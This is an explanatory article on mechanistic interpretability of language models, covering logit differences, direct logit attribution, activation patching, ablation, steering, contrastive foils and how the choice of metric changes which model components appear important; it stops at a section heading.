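# Yes-or-no preferences and logit differences as targets for interpreting language models

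## How a language model's answer is measured and traced

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by taking apart its internal computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program. Much of this research concerns language models, and nearly all large language models use the transformer design.

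A language model's full output at each step is a list of tens of thousands of scores, one for every word or word fragment that could come next. Researchers usually reduce this list to one number and try to explain that. Very often, they subtract one score from another to measure how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No", or a right answer over a wrong one. Other numbers are possible, and Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice can change which parts of a model look important.

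### From logits to a logit difference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, the surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Capitals and spaces count, so "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are usually three separate tokens.

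The probabilities come last. The model first gives each token a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Logits therefore have no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A logit of 4 means nothing by itself because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

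The logit difference is one such gap, the logit of one chosen answer minus the logit of another. For "Yes" and "No" it has a simple link to the probabilities. Dividing p_yes by p_no cancels the big sum, which leaves exp(z_yes) / exp(z_no), or exp(z_yes − z_no). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

z_yes − z_no = ln(p_yes / p_no)

This is the model's yes-no preference. It is positive when "Yes" is more likely, negative when "No" is more likely, and zero when the two are equally likely.

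Suppose a model is asked "Is the Earth flat?" and gives "Yes" a logit of 4 and "No" a logit of 10. The logit difference is 4 − 10 = −6. Since e^6 is about 403, "No" is about 403 times as probable as "Yes", and "Yes" gets 1/404, or about 0.25%, of their combined probability. The difference can be −6 even when both words are unlikely because other tokens, such as "The" or "Actually", take most of the probability.

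Researchers often give logit differences in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. Adding a fixed amount to the logit difference multiplies the odds by the same factor each time.

| Logit difference | Odds, first answer to second | First answer's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 to 403 | 0.25% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
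| 6 | 403 to 1 | 99.75% |

### The indirect object task

Much of what researchers know about these methods comes from one simple grammar task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early and modest language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", who is giving the drink. They measured the model's preference for the right word by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary".

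The task suits the purpose because a simple procedure solves it (find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the other), and because the researchers could generate as many examples as they liked from 15 sentence templates and a set of single-token names. Over 100,000 examples, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of "Mary" over "John", so "John" cannot account for much of the remaining probability, and most of it must go to other tokens. That is probably also why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of just 79.7% for the same model on the task, since the usual scoring counts an answer as correct only if "Mary" is more probable than every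 other token in the vocabulary.

Some of the logit difference on any single prompt is unrelated to grammar. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) reports that a fixed bias in the model's last step raises the logit of "John", the more common token, by about 1 relative to "Mary", on prompts where the whole difference is about 3. Nanda corrects for this by averaging over a pair of prompts, one where "Mary" is the right answer and a mirror image where "John" is. The bias lowers the difference on the first prompt and raises it equally on the second, so it cancels in the average.

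### Splitting the difference among the model's parts

A transformer represents each token position as a long vector of numbers. The vector begins as an embedding, a learned code for the token at that position, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer of a standard transformer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position on its own. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

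Each component takes the vector as input, computes something and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The heads within a layer also add their outputs independently, so the sum can be split further by head.

At the end, the model normalises the residual stream at the last position, which brings the vector to a standard size, and then computes the logits. Every token in the vocabulary has its own output vector, stored in what researchers call the unembedding matrix. The token's logit is the dot product of its output vector u with the normalised stream h: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. (Some models also add a constant for each token.) Subtracting one logit from another gives

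z_yes − z_no = h · u_yes − h · u_no = h · (u_yes − u_no)

The yes-no preference depends only on how far the final stream points along one direction, the output vector for "Yes" minus the output vector for "No". Changes to the stream at right angles to this direction have no effect on the preference. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) calls this direction the "logit difference direction".

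Since the stream is a sum, its projection on that direction is a sum too. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write the identity out for recent models:

z_yes − z_no = (w · e + Σ w · a + Σ w · m) / ρ

The embedding is e, the attention heads' outputs are the a's and the MLPs' outputs are the m's. The vector w is the difference between the two output vectors, adjusted for some fixed weights in the final normalisation, and ρ is the overall size of the stream before normalisation. Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution to the answer. Researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution. In the flat-Earth example, one head might contribute −5, one MLP −2 and everything else together +1, for a total of −6. A component can raise all logits by the same amount without changing any probability, so attributing a single logit requires an extra correction.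 *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that this constant cancels in a logit difference.

All components share ρ and affect it, so a change in the size of the stream can rescale all the contributions together. Within one run of the model, ρ is a fixed number and the contributions add up exactly to the preference. Gao and Gao checked this on Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers. Their prompts list sentences with made-up labels (such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after unpleasant ones) and end with a new sentence for the model to label. The sum of the contributions matched the model's preference for the right label with a mean error of 0.045 nats. On prompts with twelve labelled examples, the preference averaged 0.68 nats. Attention heads in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66 nats, those in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11.

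The heads in layers 21 to 29 may still be important, because direct attribution counts only what each component itself writes along the chosen direction. A head can affect the answer entirely through a later head that uses its output, in which case its direct contribution may be close to zero. To detect this indirect influence, an investigator has to intervene in the model and observe what changes.

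### Activation patching

The standard way to interfere is activation patching. An activation is any of the numbers or vectors that the model computes on its way to the output, and patching means replacing an activation in one run with the same activation from another run. The investigator starts from two prompts that differ in one detail and so call for different answers. For the indirect object task, the clean prompt can be "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt can be the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". Its right answer is "John". Then come three runs:

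1. The clean run. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. The corrupted run. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John".
3. The patched run. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, such as the output of one attention head, put in the saved activation from the clean run. Let everything after that point compute as usual, and record the logit difference again.

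The investigator repeats the third run for each place of interest. To make the results comparable, Zhang and Nanda divide the change by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

normalised patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD stands for logit difference. If it is +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +1.5 in the patched run, the effect is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so the patch has closed three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean value. The effect can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots the clean value, or fall below 0 if it pushes the answer further in the wrong direction. The same formula works on outputs that are not words. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it to small networks that predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a number-theoretic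 property.

Nanda ran this experiment on GPT-2 small with almost the same pair of sentences, patching the entire residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the second mention of the giver ("John" or "Mary" before "gave") restored the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved directly to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. This is good evidence about where the information travels, but weaker evidence about what the model does with it. Nanda notes that more than one algorithm could produce the same results.

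Patching also measures indirect effects, which direct attribution misses. Gao and Gao replaced the sentence in one labelled example in the prompt with one of the opposite kind, so that "foo", say, now followed an unpleasant sentence. They then patched the outputs of twenty heads, from layers that had looked unimportant, from the changed prompt into the original one. On one set of prompts with rare-word labels, those heads accounted for 1.08 of the 1.80 nats by which the full change moved the answer, or sixty percent. For a similar flip on a different set of prompts, all the attention in those layers had directly contributed only about a quarter of the change. The comparison is inexact because the prompts differ, but the gap is large, and most of those heads' effect evidently reaches the output through later components.

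Patches can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call patching from clean to corrupted denoising and the reverse noising, and they warn that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose that a component C produces the right answer only if both A and B feed it the right signal. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone in the clean run ruins the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring A works and breaking A does no harm. Wang and colleagues found an example of this second case in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the right name into the output mainly when the heads that normally do so are disabled.

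Patching in either direction can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds parts of the model that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it misses any part that establishes that the answer should be a country, since that part does the same thing in both runs.

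### Ablation and steering

Ablation, which needs no second prompt, means removing a component's output and measuring how far the logit difference falls. Researchers also call this "knocking out" the component. Setting the output to zero is crude because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the output's usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, so they used mean ablation, replacing each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name comes next, and loses whatever varies, such as which name it is.

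In steering, the investigator multiplies a chosen vector, the steering vector, by some strength and adds it to the residual stream while the model runs. If they add it just before the final normalisation, its effect on the yes-no preference depends mostly on how far it points along the direction from "No" to "Yes". If they add it earlier, it can change what all the later layers compute, so its effect is much harder to predict from the vector alone.

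The strength of the added vector also matters, since a large enough vector will disturb almost any model. Gao and Gao set the strength to the amount by which the stream naturally differs along the chosen direction between two matched prompts. One of their vectors signals that some label has already appeared twice. They knocked out the heads that normally detect repeats, then added this vector on prompts where no label repeats. The preference for the right label rose by 0.58 nats at the natural strength and by 0.90 nats at double that. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length to check that the effect came from the direction and not just the size.

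## Why investigators compare a right answer with a wrong one

GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" for many reasons. The text is English, and "to" needs a noun after it. People in a story tend to come up again, so a name already in the sentence is a good guess. And John is giving the drink, so he is probably not the one receiving it. The model presumably has some machinery for each of these. An investigator who asks only why it predicted "Mary" will find all of that machinery, most of which has nothing to do with working out who got the drink.

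It is easier to explain why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John" than to explain why it predicted "Mary" at all. Both words are names, both appear in the sentence, and both are grammatical after "to". Anything that raises their logits equally cancels out in the difference, which leaves the computation that distinguishes the two people.

In philosophy, a contrastive explanation explains why one thing happened instead of a specific alternative, called the foil. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) takes this idea from the philosopher Peter Lipton and applies it to language models. In one of its examples, GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A standard method for finding the most influential input word picks "from". That word does explain why the next one ends in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit just as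 well. When the foil is "crying", the most influential word is "dog". When the foil is "walking", it is "stop", because "barking" is more negative than "walking".

### Minimal pairs

Researchers were already comparing right words with wrong ones years earlier, to test whether neural networks had learned grammar. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) studied LSTMs, a type of network common before the transformer. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", but "cabinet" is closer and might lead the network to predict "is". Checking whether "are" is more probable than "is" tests agreement much better than looking at the probability of "are" alone, because many other verbs could come next. A network they trained specifically to predict whether the verb was singular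 or plural made few mistakes. Another, trained only to predict the next word, did worse than chance on the harder sentences.

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) used what linguists call minimal pairs, here pairs of whole sentences that are as similar as possible except that one is grammatical and the other is not. *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark by Alex Warstadt and colleagues, contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs. One pair is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, and its score is the percentage of pairs it gets right.

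The comparison is fair only if the two sentences match in other respects. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) identifies length and word frequency as the factors to control for. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an extra word or a rare word will usually lower it, whether or not the sentence is grammatical. *BLiMP* generates its sentences from templates to keep these factors equal, but the 2023 paper argues that the resulting sentences often have implausible meanings and vary too little in structure. A high score on them is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model handles ordinary text.

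### From tests to causal experiments

A minimal pair can show that a model prefers the right word, but not how it arrives at that preference. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) combined the comparison with interventions inside the model to study gender bias. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time. With "man" in place of "nurse", "she" falls to 2.4% and "he" rises to 31.5%. They divided the probability of "he" by that of "she", which gives 0.14 for the nurse and 13.1 for the man. The logarithm of this ratio is a logit difference, which rises from about −2.0 to 2.6. The ratio leaves out all other words, which have about three quarters of the probability in the nurse example.

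Vig and colleagues then kept the word "nurse" in the prompt but set one neuron or attention head to the value it would have had with "man". This is the same technique as activation patching, but they called it causal mediation analysis, a term from statistics. Researchers use causal mediation analysis to separate, for example, a drug's direct effect on a patient from the effect of aspirin taken for the drug's side effects. Here, the neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin. Vig and colleagues found that relatively few components accounted for much of the gender bias.

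Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, brought the method back to grammar. They changed the subject of a sentence from singular to plural or the reverse ("author" to "authors") and measured how far the ratio between the two verb forms moved:

total effect = (odds of the right verb, singular subject) × (odds of the right verb, plural subject) − 1

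A fixed bias toward plural verbs lowers the first odds and raises the second by the same factor, so it cancels in the product. That is useful because GPT-2 seemed to have this bias. Its odds in favour of the right verb were always higher for plural subjects, whatever came between subject and verb.

When the verb directly followed its subject, the average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size. This corresponds to a logit difference of at most 3.5 to 4.3 per prompt, and probably less, since a few prompts with enormous ratios can raise the average ratio. For models with random weights, the total effect was always close to zero. Patching single neurons suggested that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which works only when the subject and verb are adjacent. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) continues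 this work and argues that earlier causal studies largely neglected whether different constructions share the same attention heads.

Wang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their work on the indirect object task, using names instead of verb forms. They traced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" back from the output, one group of attention heads at a time. Some heads copy a name into the output, others make those heads less likely to copy the name that occurs twice, and others detect the repetition. These findings don't explain how the model comes to predict a name at all, and the comparison was unlikely to reveal this because both answers are names.

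### Do contrastive explanations work better?

Yin and Neubig tested whether adding a foil improves an explanation. They took three existing methods that score each input word's influence and applied them to the difference between the right word's output and the foil's. The simplest method is erasure, which removes a word from the input and measures how much the output changes. In the contrastive version, a word's score is how much the logit difference falls when that word is removed.

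For the first test, the researchers chose 12 of the *BLiMP* sets and wrote rules to identify the word that makes one answer right, such as "teenagers" for "themselves". They then checked how high each method ranked that word. Each method's score was the average of one divided by the word's rank, so always ranking it first would score 1 and always ranking it second would score 0.5. Comparing the right answer with the wrong one raised erasure's score from 0.61 to 0.65 in GPT-2 and from 0.64 to 0.71 in GPT-Neo, a similar model. The other two methods also improved. But random rankings scored 0.58 and 0.59, so none of the methods was especially good at finding the word. The contrastive versions were also clearly better only when the model preferred the right answer.

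In the second test, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% with erasure explanations, and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. Making another method contrastive raised accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6%. Yin and Neubig report these gains as statistically significant, but they are small. When GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, the students did little better than chance, even with contrastive explanations.

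The evidence that foils help people predict what a model will do is fairly modest. Given these results, I think the stronger argument for foils is logical. Without a foil, it isn't clear which of the model's many decisions the explanation is about.

### How the foil sets the question

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that three components add the following amounts to the logits of four possible next words in the sentence about John and Mary:

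| Component | "Mary" | "John" | "Sarah" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all names | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Raises names already in the sentence | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Favours the name that occurs once | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the foil's column from Mary's gives each component's contribution to the logit difference:

| Component | Foil "John" | Foil "Sarah" | Foil "the" | Average of the three |
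|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all names | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Raises names already in the sentence | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Favours the name that occurs once | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |

With "John" as the foil, the comparison reveals only the component that tracks which name occurs once. With "Sarah", the most important component is the one that repeats names from the sentence. With "the", all three components matter. Averaging over several foils makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it also mixes several questions, which makes it harder to say what the components are for.

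Yin and Neubig found the same pattern in GPT-2's use of its input. They kept the right word fixed, tried 10,000 foils and grouped the foils for which similar input words mattered. When the right word was "he", the foils "she", "her", "hers" and "herself" formed one group. When it was "black", other colours formed one group, and words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English" formed another. In predicting "black", the model relied on different context to rule out a colour than to rule out a nationality.

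Their method scores input words but not the parts of the model. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, split the logit difference between the right word and the foil by layer, attention head and input word. They also split the MLPs' contributions and found single units with narrow functions. One unit raises the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", which helps the model choose "movie" over "movies" after "William described this". If the foil were "book", which is also singular, the unit would presumably raise both words' logits by similar amounts and contribute little to the difference.

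### How large a preference is large enough

Before looking for the mechanism behind a right answer, an investigator should check that the model actually prefers it. A logit difference of 3 splits the probability of the two answers 95 to 5, but a difference of 0.2 splits it only 55 to 45. At 0.2, there may be no mechanism for getting the answer right, because a fixed bias towards one answer could easily produce the whole preference. In GPT-2 small, for example, the fixed bias towards "John" is about 1, five times as large.

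A small preference also makes patching results unreliable. Suppose the logit difference is 0.2 on the clean prompt and −0.2 on the corrupted prompt. The gap is 0.4, so an irrelevant disturbance of 0.1 changes the normalised patching effect by 0.25, and the patched component appears to account for a quarter of the behaviour. If the values are 3 and −3, the same disturbance changes the effect by less than 0.02.

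No single threshold would suit every task, because the amount of noise differs between tasks. Gao and Gao's prompts with made-up labels gave a mean preference of only 0.68, or about two to one. That can be enough when an experiment averages over many prompts, but it would be weak evidence for any single prompt.

### Averages and single prompts

The average logit difference can be well above zero even when the model favors the wrong answer on some prompts. If the difference is 3 on eighty prompts and −2 on twenty, the average is 2, although the wrong answer has the higher logit on a fifth of the prompts.

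Wang and colleagues produced a real case of this. The circuit they found in GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, so they wrote passages in which both names occur twice, by adding a sentence about Mary ("Mary had a good day") before the one in which John gives her something. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. A difference of 1.23 still corresponds to odds of more than 3 to 1 for the right name, but the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence did not cause the drop by itself, because when the sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the mean rose slightly to 3.64 and the model preferred the wrong name on only 0.4% of prompts.

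Errors often cluster in one type of prompt. Linzen and colleagues' network for predicting singular or plural verbs was wrong in just 0.83% of all cases, but in 17.6% of those where four misleading nouns stood between subject and verb. Most sentences are so easy that a network shown only the nouns was still right about 95% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 indirect object prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The study's scoring is stricter than a comparison of the two names, so some of these failures may be prompts where the model preferred the right name to the wrong one but continued with some other word.

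It therefore helps to report the share of prompts with a positive logit difference alongside the average difference, and to break both down by type of prompt, because either can change without the other. Finlayson and colleagues expected larger models, which choose the right verb more often, to also prefer it by a wider margin, but found that they do not necessarily do so.

Many investigators avoid the problem by keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This is reasonable, because a prompt the model gets wrong can't show how it reaches the right answer. But filtering can also make a behaviour appear to exist when it doesn't. Suppose a model guesses, with a logit difference of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. After filtering, its accuracy is 100% and its average logit difference is +1. Investigators who filter should at least report how many prompts they discarded.

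Prompts that the model answers wrongly are also useful as a comparison. Ferrando and colleagues kept them and measured how much the decisive word, such as the subject that a verb must agree with, added to the logit difference. The model was considerably more likely to fail when that word contributed little. This is better evidence that the word matters than a large contribution on correctly answered prompts alone, and filtering out the wrong answers would have removed it.

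### What a yes-or-no question gains and loses

In the indirect object task, every prompt has its own pair of names, so the direction in the residual stream that separates the two answers changes from prompt to prompt. For other topics, investigators have to find a right word and a plausible wrong one, preferably of one token each. Yes-or-no questions avoid this work. "Is the Earth flat?", "Is this proof valid?" and "Did the nurse make a mistake?" all have the same two possible answers, so investigators can use one direction for every proposition they can put into words. This lets them study questions that would take a paragraph to answer in full.

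The drawback of a yes-or-no answer is that it doesn't name what the question is about. Suppose a prompt ends with "The capital of France is" and the investigator measures the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A head that writes strongly along the direction from "Rome" to "Paris" is adding something specific to those two cities. If the prompt is instead "Is Paris the capital of France?", a head that pushes towards "Yes" may be passing on the result of checking the fact, or it may push towards "Yes" whatever the question is. Direct attribution can't distinguish these cases, because the direction from "No" to "Yes" is the same in both.

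In an early example of this trade-off, Linzen and colleagues trained one network to predict the verb's number and another to judge whole sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, without marking which verb was at fault. The second network made only slightly more errors. But if it judges "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" ungrammatical, we can't tell whether the verb or something else led to that judgment, whereas a choice between "is" and "are" concerns one word at a known place.

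Because "Yes" and "No" can answer questions on any subject, the investigator has to choose prompts that isolate the content being studied. "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of Italy?" differ in one word and have opposite answers, so patching between them can locate the parts of the model that respond to the country. The set also needs about as many false propositions as true ones. If every proposition is true, a model that always prefers "Yes" will have a large average logit difference and answer every prompt correctly.

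## Logit difference, probability and other measures compared

Once investigators have a right answer and a foil, they must decide how to score the model's output. They can subtract the foil's logit from the right answer's, track the right answer's probability, check whether that answer ranks first, or compare the whole output before and after an intervention. The same component can look decisive by one measure and irrelevant by another.

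### One boost, six measures

Most published work uses one of six measures:

- The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the foil's.
- The single logit is the right answer's raw score, with nothing subtracted.
- The probability is the right answer's share after softmax.
- The log probability is the natural logarithm of that share. It is 0 when the model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise.
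- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer comes first, either among all tokens or among a short list. A related measure is the answer's rank.
- KL divergence compares two complete outputs. If q is the reference distribution and p is the one under test, it equals Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i), summed over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two match exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and does nothing else. For simplicity, suppose also that "Mary" and "John" share all the probability. The table shows the effect from five starting points. The last column is the KL divergence of the output with the component from the output without it.

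| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Gain in points | Gain in log probability | Top answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.25% to 1.8% | 1.6 | 1.98 | stays "John" | 0.01 |
| −3 to −1 | 4.7% to 26.9% | 22.2 | 1.74 | stays "John" | 0.17 |
| −1 to 1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 46.2 | 1.00 | becomes "Mary" | 0.46 |
| 1 to 3 | 73.1% to 95.3% | 22.2 | 0.26 | stays "Mary" | 0.27 |
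| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.75% | 1.6 | 0.02 | stays "Mary" | 0.02 |

The component raises the logit difference by 2 in every row, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The gain in probability, however, is almost thirty times larger in the middle row than in the top or bottom one. If the odds start at 1 to 403, "Mary" is still very unlikely after the increase, and if "Mary" already has 98% of the probability, there is little left to gain.

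Log probability works well at the top of the table, where the gain is close to 2, but it stops rising at the bottom because it cannot exceed 0. Heimersheim and Nanda call this problem saturation. KL divergence also depends on the starting point, and it has no sign. From a logit difference of 0, adding 2 to "Mary" and adding 2 to "John" both give a KL divergence of 0.43. Researchers who use it therefore need a target. Zhang and Nanda use the clean run as the target and count a patch as helpful if it brings the output closer to that run.

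The single logit also rises by 2 in every row, so this example doesn't distinguish it from the logit difference. The two measures differ when a component acts on both names. Suppose "Mary" has 49% of the probability, "John" has 1.4% and other tokens have the rest, which is close to GPT-2 small's average on this task. If a head adds 2 to the logits of both names, the probability of "Mary" rises to 86% and her logit rises by 2, but the logit difference stays at 3.56. Zhang and Nanda use a head of this kind to argue for the logit difference, because such a head doesn't help the model choose between the two names.

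### Thresholds and partial credit

Accuracy changes in only one row of the table, where "Mary" overtakes "John", so it is a poor guide to behaviour that several components produce together. Suppose the logit difference is −5 in the corrupted run and +1 in the clean run, and three components contribute 2 each. Restoring just one of them raises the logit difference to −3, but accuracy doesn't change because "John" is still ahead.

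Restoring one of the three in the corrupted run gives a logit difference of −3. The model still prefers "John", so measured by accuracy, none of the three matters. Corrupting one of them in the clean run gives a logit difference of −1. The model switches to "John", so measured by accuracy, each of the three accounts for the whole behaviour. Measured by logit difference, each accounts for a third of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs in both experiments. Measured by probability, each accounts for 6% of the gap in the first experiment and 64% in the second.

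Here the components' contributions add up. The measure alone makes the mechanism seem to need all its parts at once, because restoring one component appears to do nothing while corrupting one ruins the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda show a milder version in GPT-2 medium, which they patched at successive layers on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped at around layer 15. Its probability jumped at around layer 17 and then flattened out, although the logit difference rose only modestly at that layer. Someone looking for the layer where "Paris" becomes the model's answer could therefore pick either one, depending on which measure they plotted. Heimersheim and Nanda accept accuracy for checking a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model gets the answer right, but recommend continuous measures for finding the circuit.

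### Where the choice changed the result

Zhang and Nanda tested how much this matters in practice, including in an experiment on factual recall. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, retrieves facts mainly in MLPs at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with different answers, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. They patched the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, at every token position, then added up the effects at the last subject token and divided by the effects at the middle subject tokens.

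The ratio was 4.33 by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference, so the last token hardly stood out by the second measure. Another test used Meng and colleagues' way of corrupting the prompt, which adds random noise to the subject's embeddings instead of changing the words. The ratio in that test was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the two measures disagreed about which tokens mattered more. Other window sizes gave the same pattern, as did GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

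The shape of the probability curve probably explains much of this. The average logit difference on these prompts was 6.85, and since Zhang and Nanda used each pair in both directions, the corrupted runs started from about −6.85. If only two answers are possible, a patch that adds 5 to the logit difference raises the right answer's probability by about 14 points, while one that adds 10 raises it by about 96, so an effect twice as large in logits looks about seven times as large in probability. Nobody has independently established where GPT-2 XL retrieves these facts, so the experiment can't show which ratio is closer to the truth, but it does show that the evidence for the last subject token is weaker than the probability plots suggest.

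*Attribution Patching* offers a related guess about the 2022 study, which patched ten layers at a time. Patching a single layer might close much of the gap in log probability but barely change the probability, so only patching a wide window of layers would show an effect. Zhang and Nanda's results don't straightforwardly support this. When they patched single layers at the last subject token, they found at most a weak peak in the middle layers, whichever measure they used.

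In their other main experiment, Zhang and Nanda returned to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that work against the correct name, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer 10, head 7 and layer 11, head 10, counting from zero). Zhang and Nanda corrupted 500 prompts by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", patched each head in turn, and flagged any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They found both opposing heads when they measured effects by logit difference, but missed 11.10 when they used probability.

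In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of just 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off for a negative effect was about −0.027, so a head had to remove almost all the remaining probability to cross it. Head 11.10 removed 0.022, which was not enough. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and they missed both heads by probability but could still detect them by logit difference.

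They ran similar comparisons with other corruptions and tasks. The table gives the number of heads they flagged when they corrupted prompts by changing words, with the number of opposing heads in brackets. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function, and the counts are for heads at particular token positions.

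| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, second "John" changed | 7 (2) | 6 (1) | 7 (2) |
| Indirect object, first two names changed | 5 (2) | 1 (0) | 3 (0) |
| Greater-than | 5 (0) | 3 (0) | 5 (1) |
| Docstring | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The second row has the widest proportional gap between the logit difference and probability. The corrupted prompt no longer contains the right name, so that name's probability is presumably close to zero. Wang and colleagues had identified three heads that copy the right name into the output. Zhang and Nanda found all three, plus the two opposing heads, when they used the logit difference, but only one of the five when they used probability. KL divergence also missed both opposing heads.

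A longer list of heads is not necessarily better, because some of the extra heads could be false positives. In the indirect object task, the extra heads all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by more laborious methods. In the greater-than task, earlier studies had found four of the five heads that logit difference flagged.

Measures based on probability can also exaggerate a patch's effect. In an arithmetic task, Zhang and Nanda tried a measure from earlier work that includes the gain in the right answer's probability divided by the starting probability. For a gain of 0.1, this part of the score is 100 if the probability starts at 0.001, but 1 if it starts at 0.1. The measure produced very sharp peaks, mainly because the starting probabilities were tiny.

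### The case for the logit difference, and for adding probabilities

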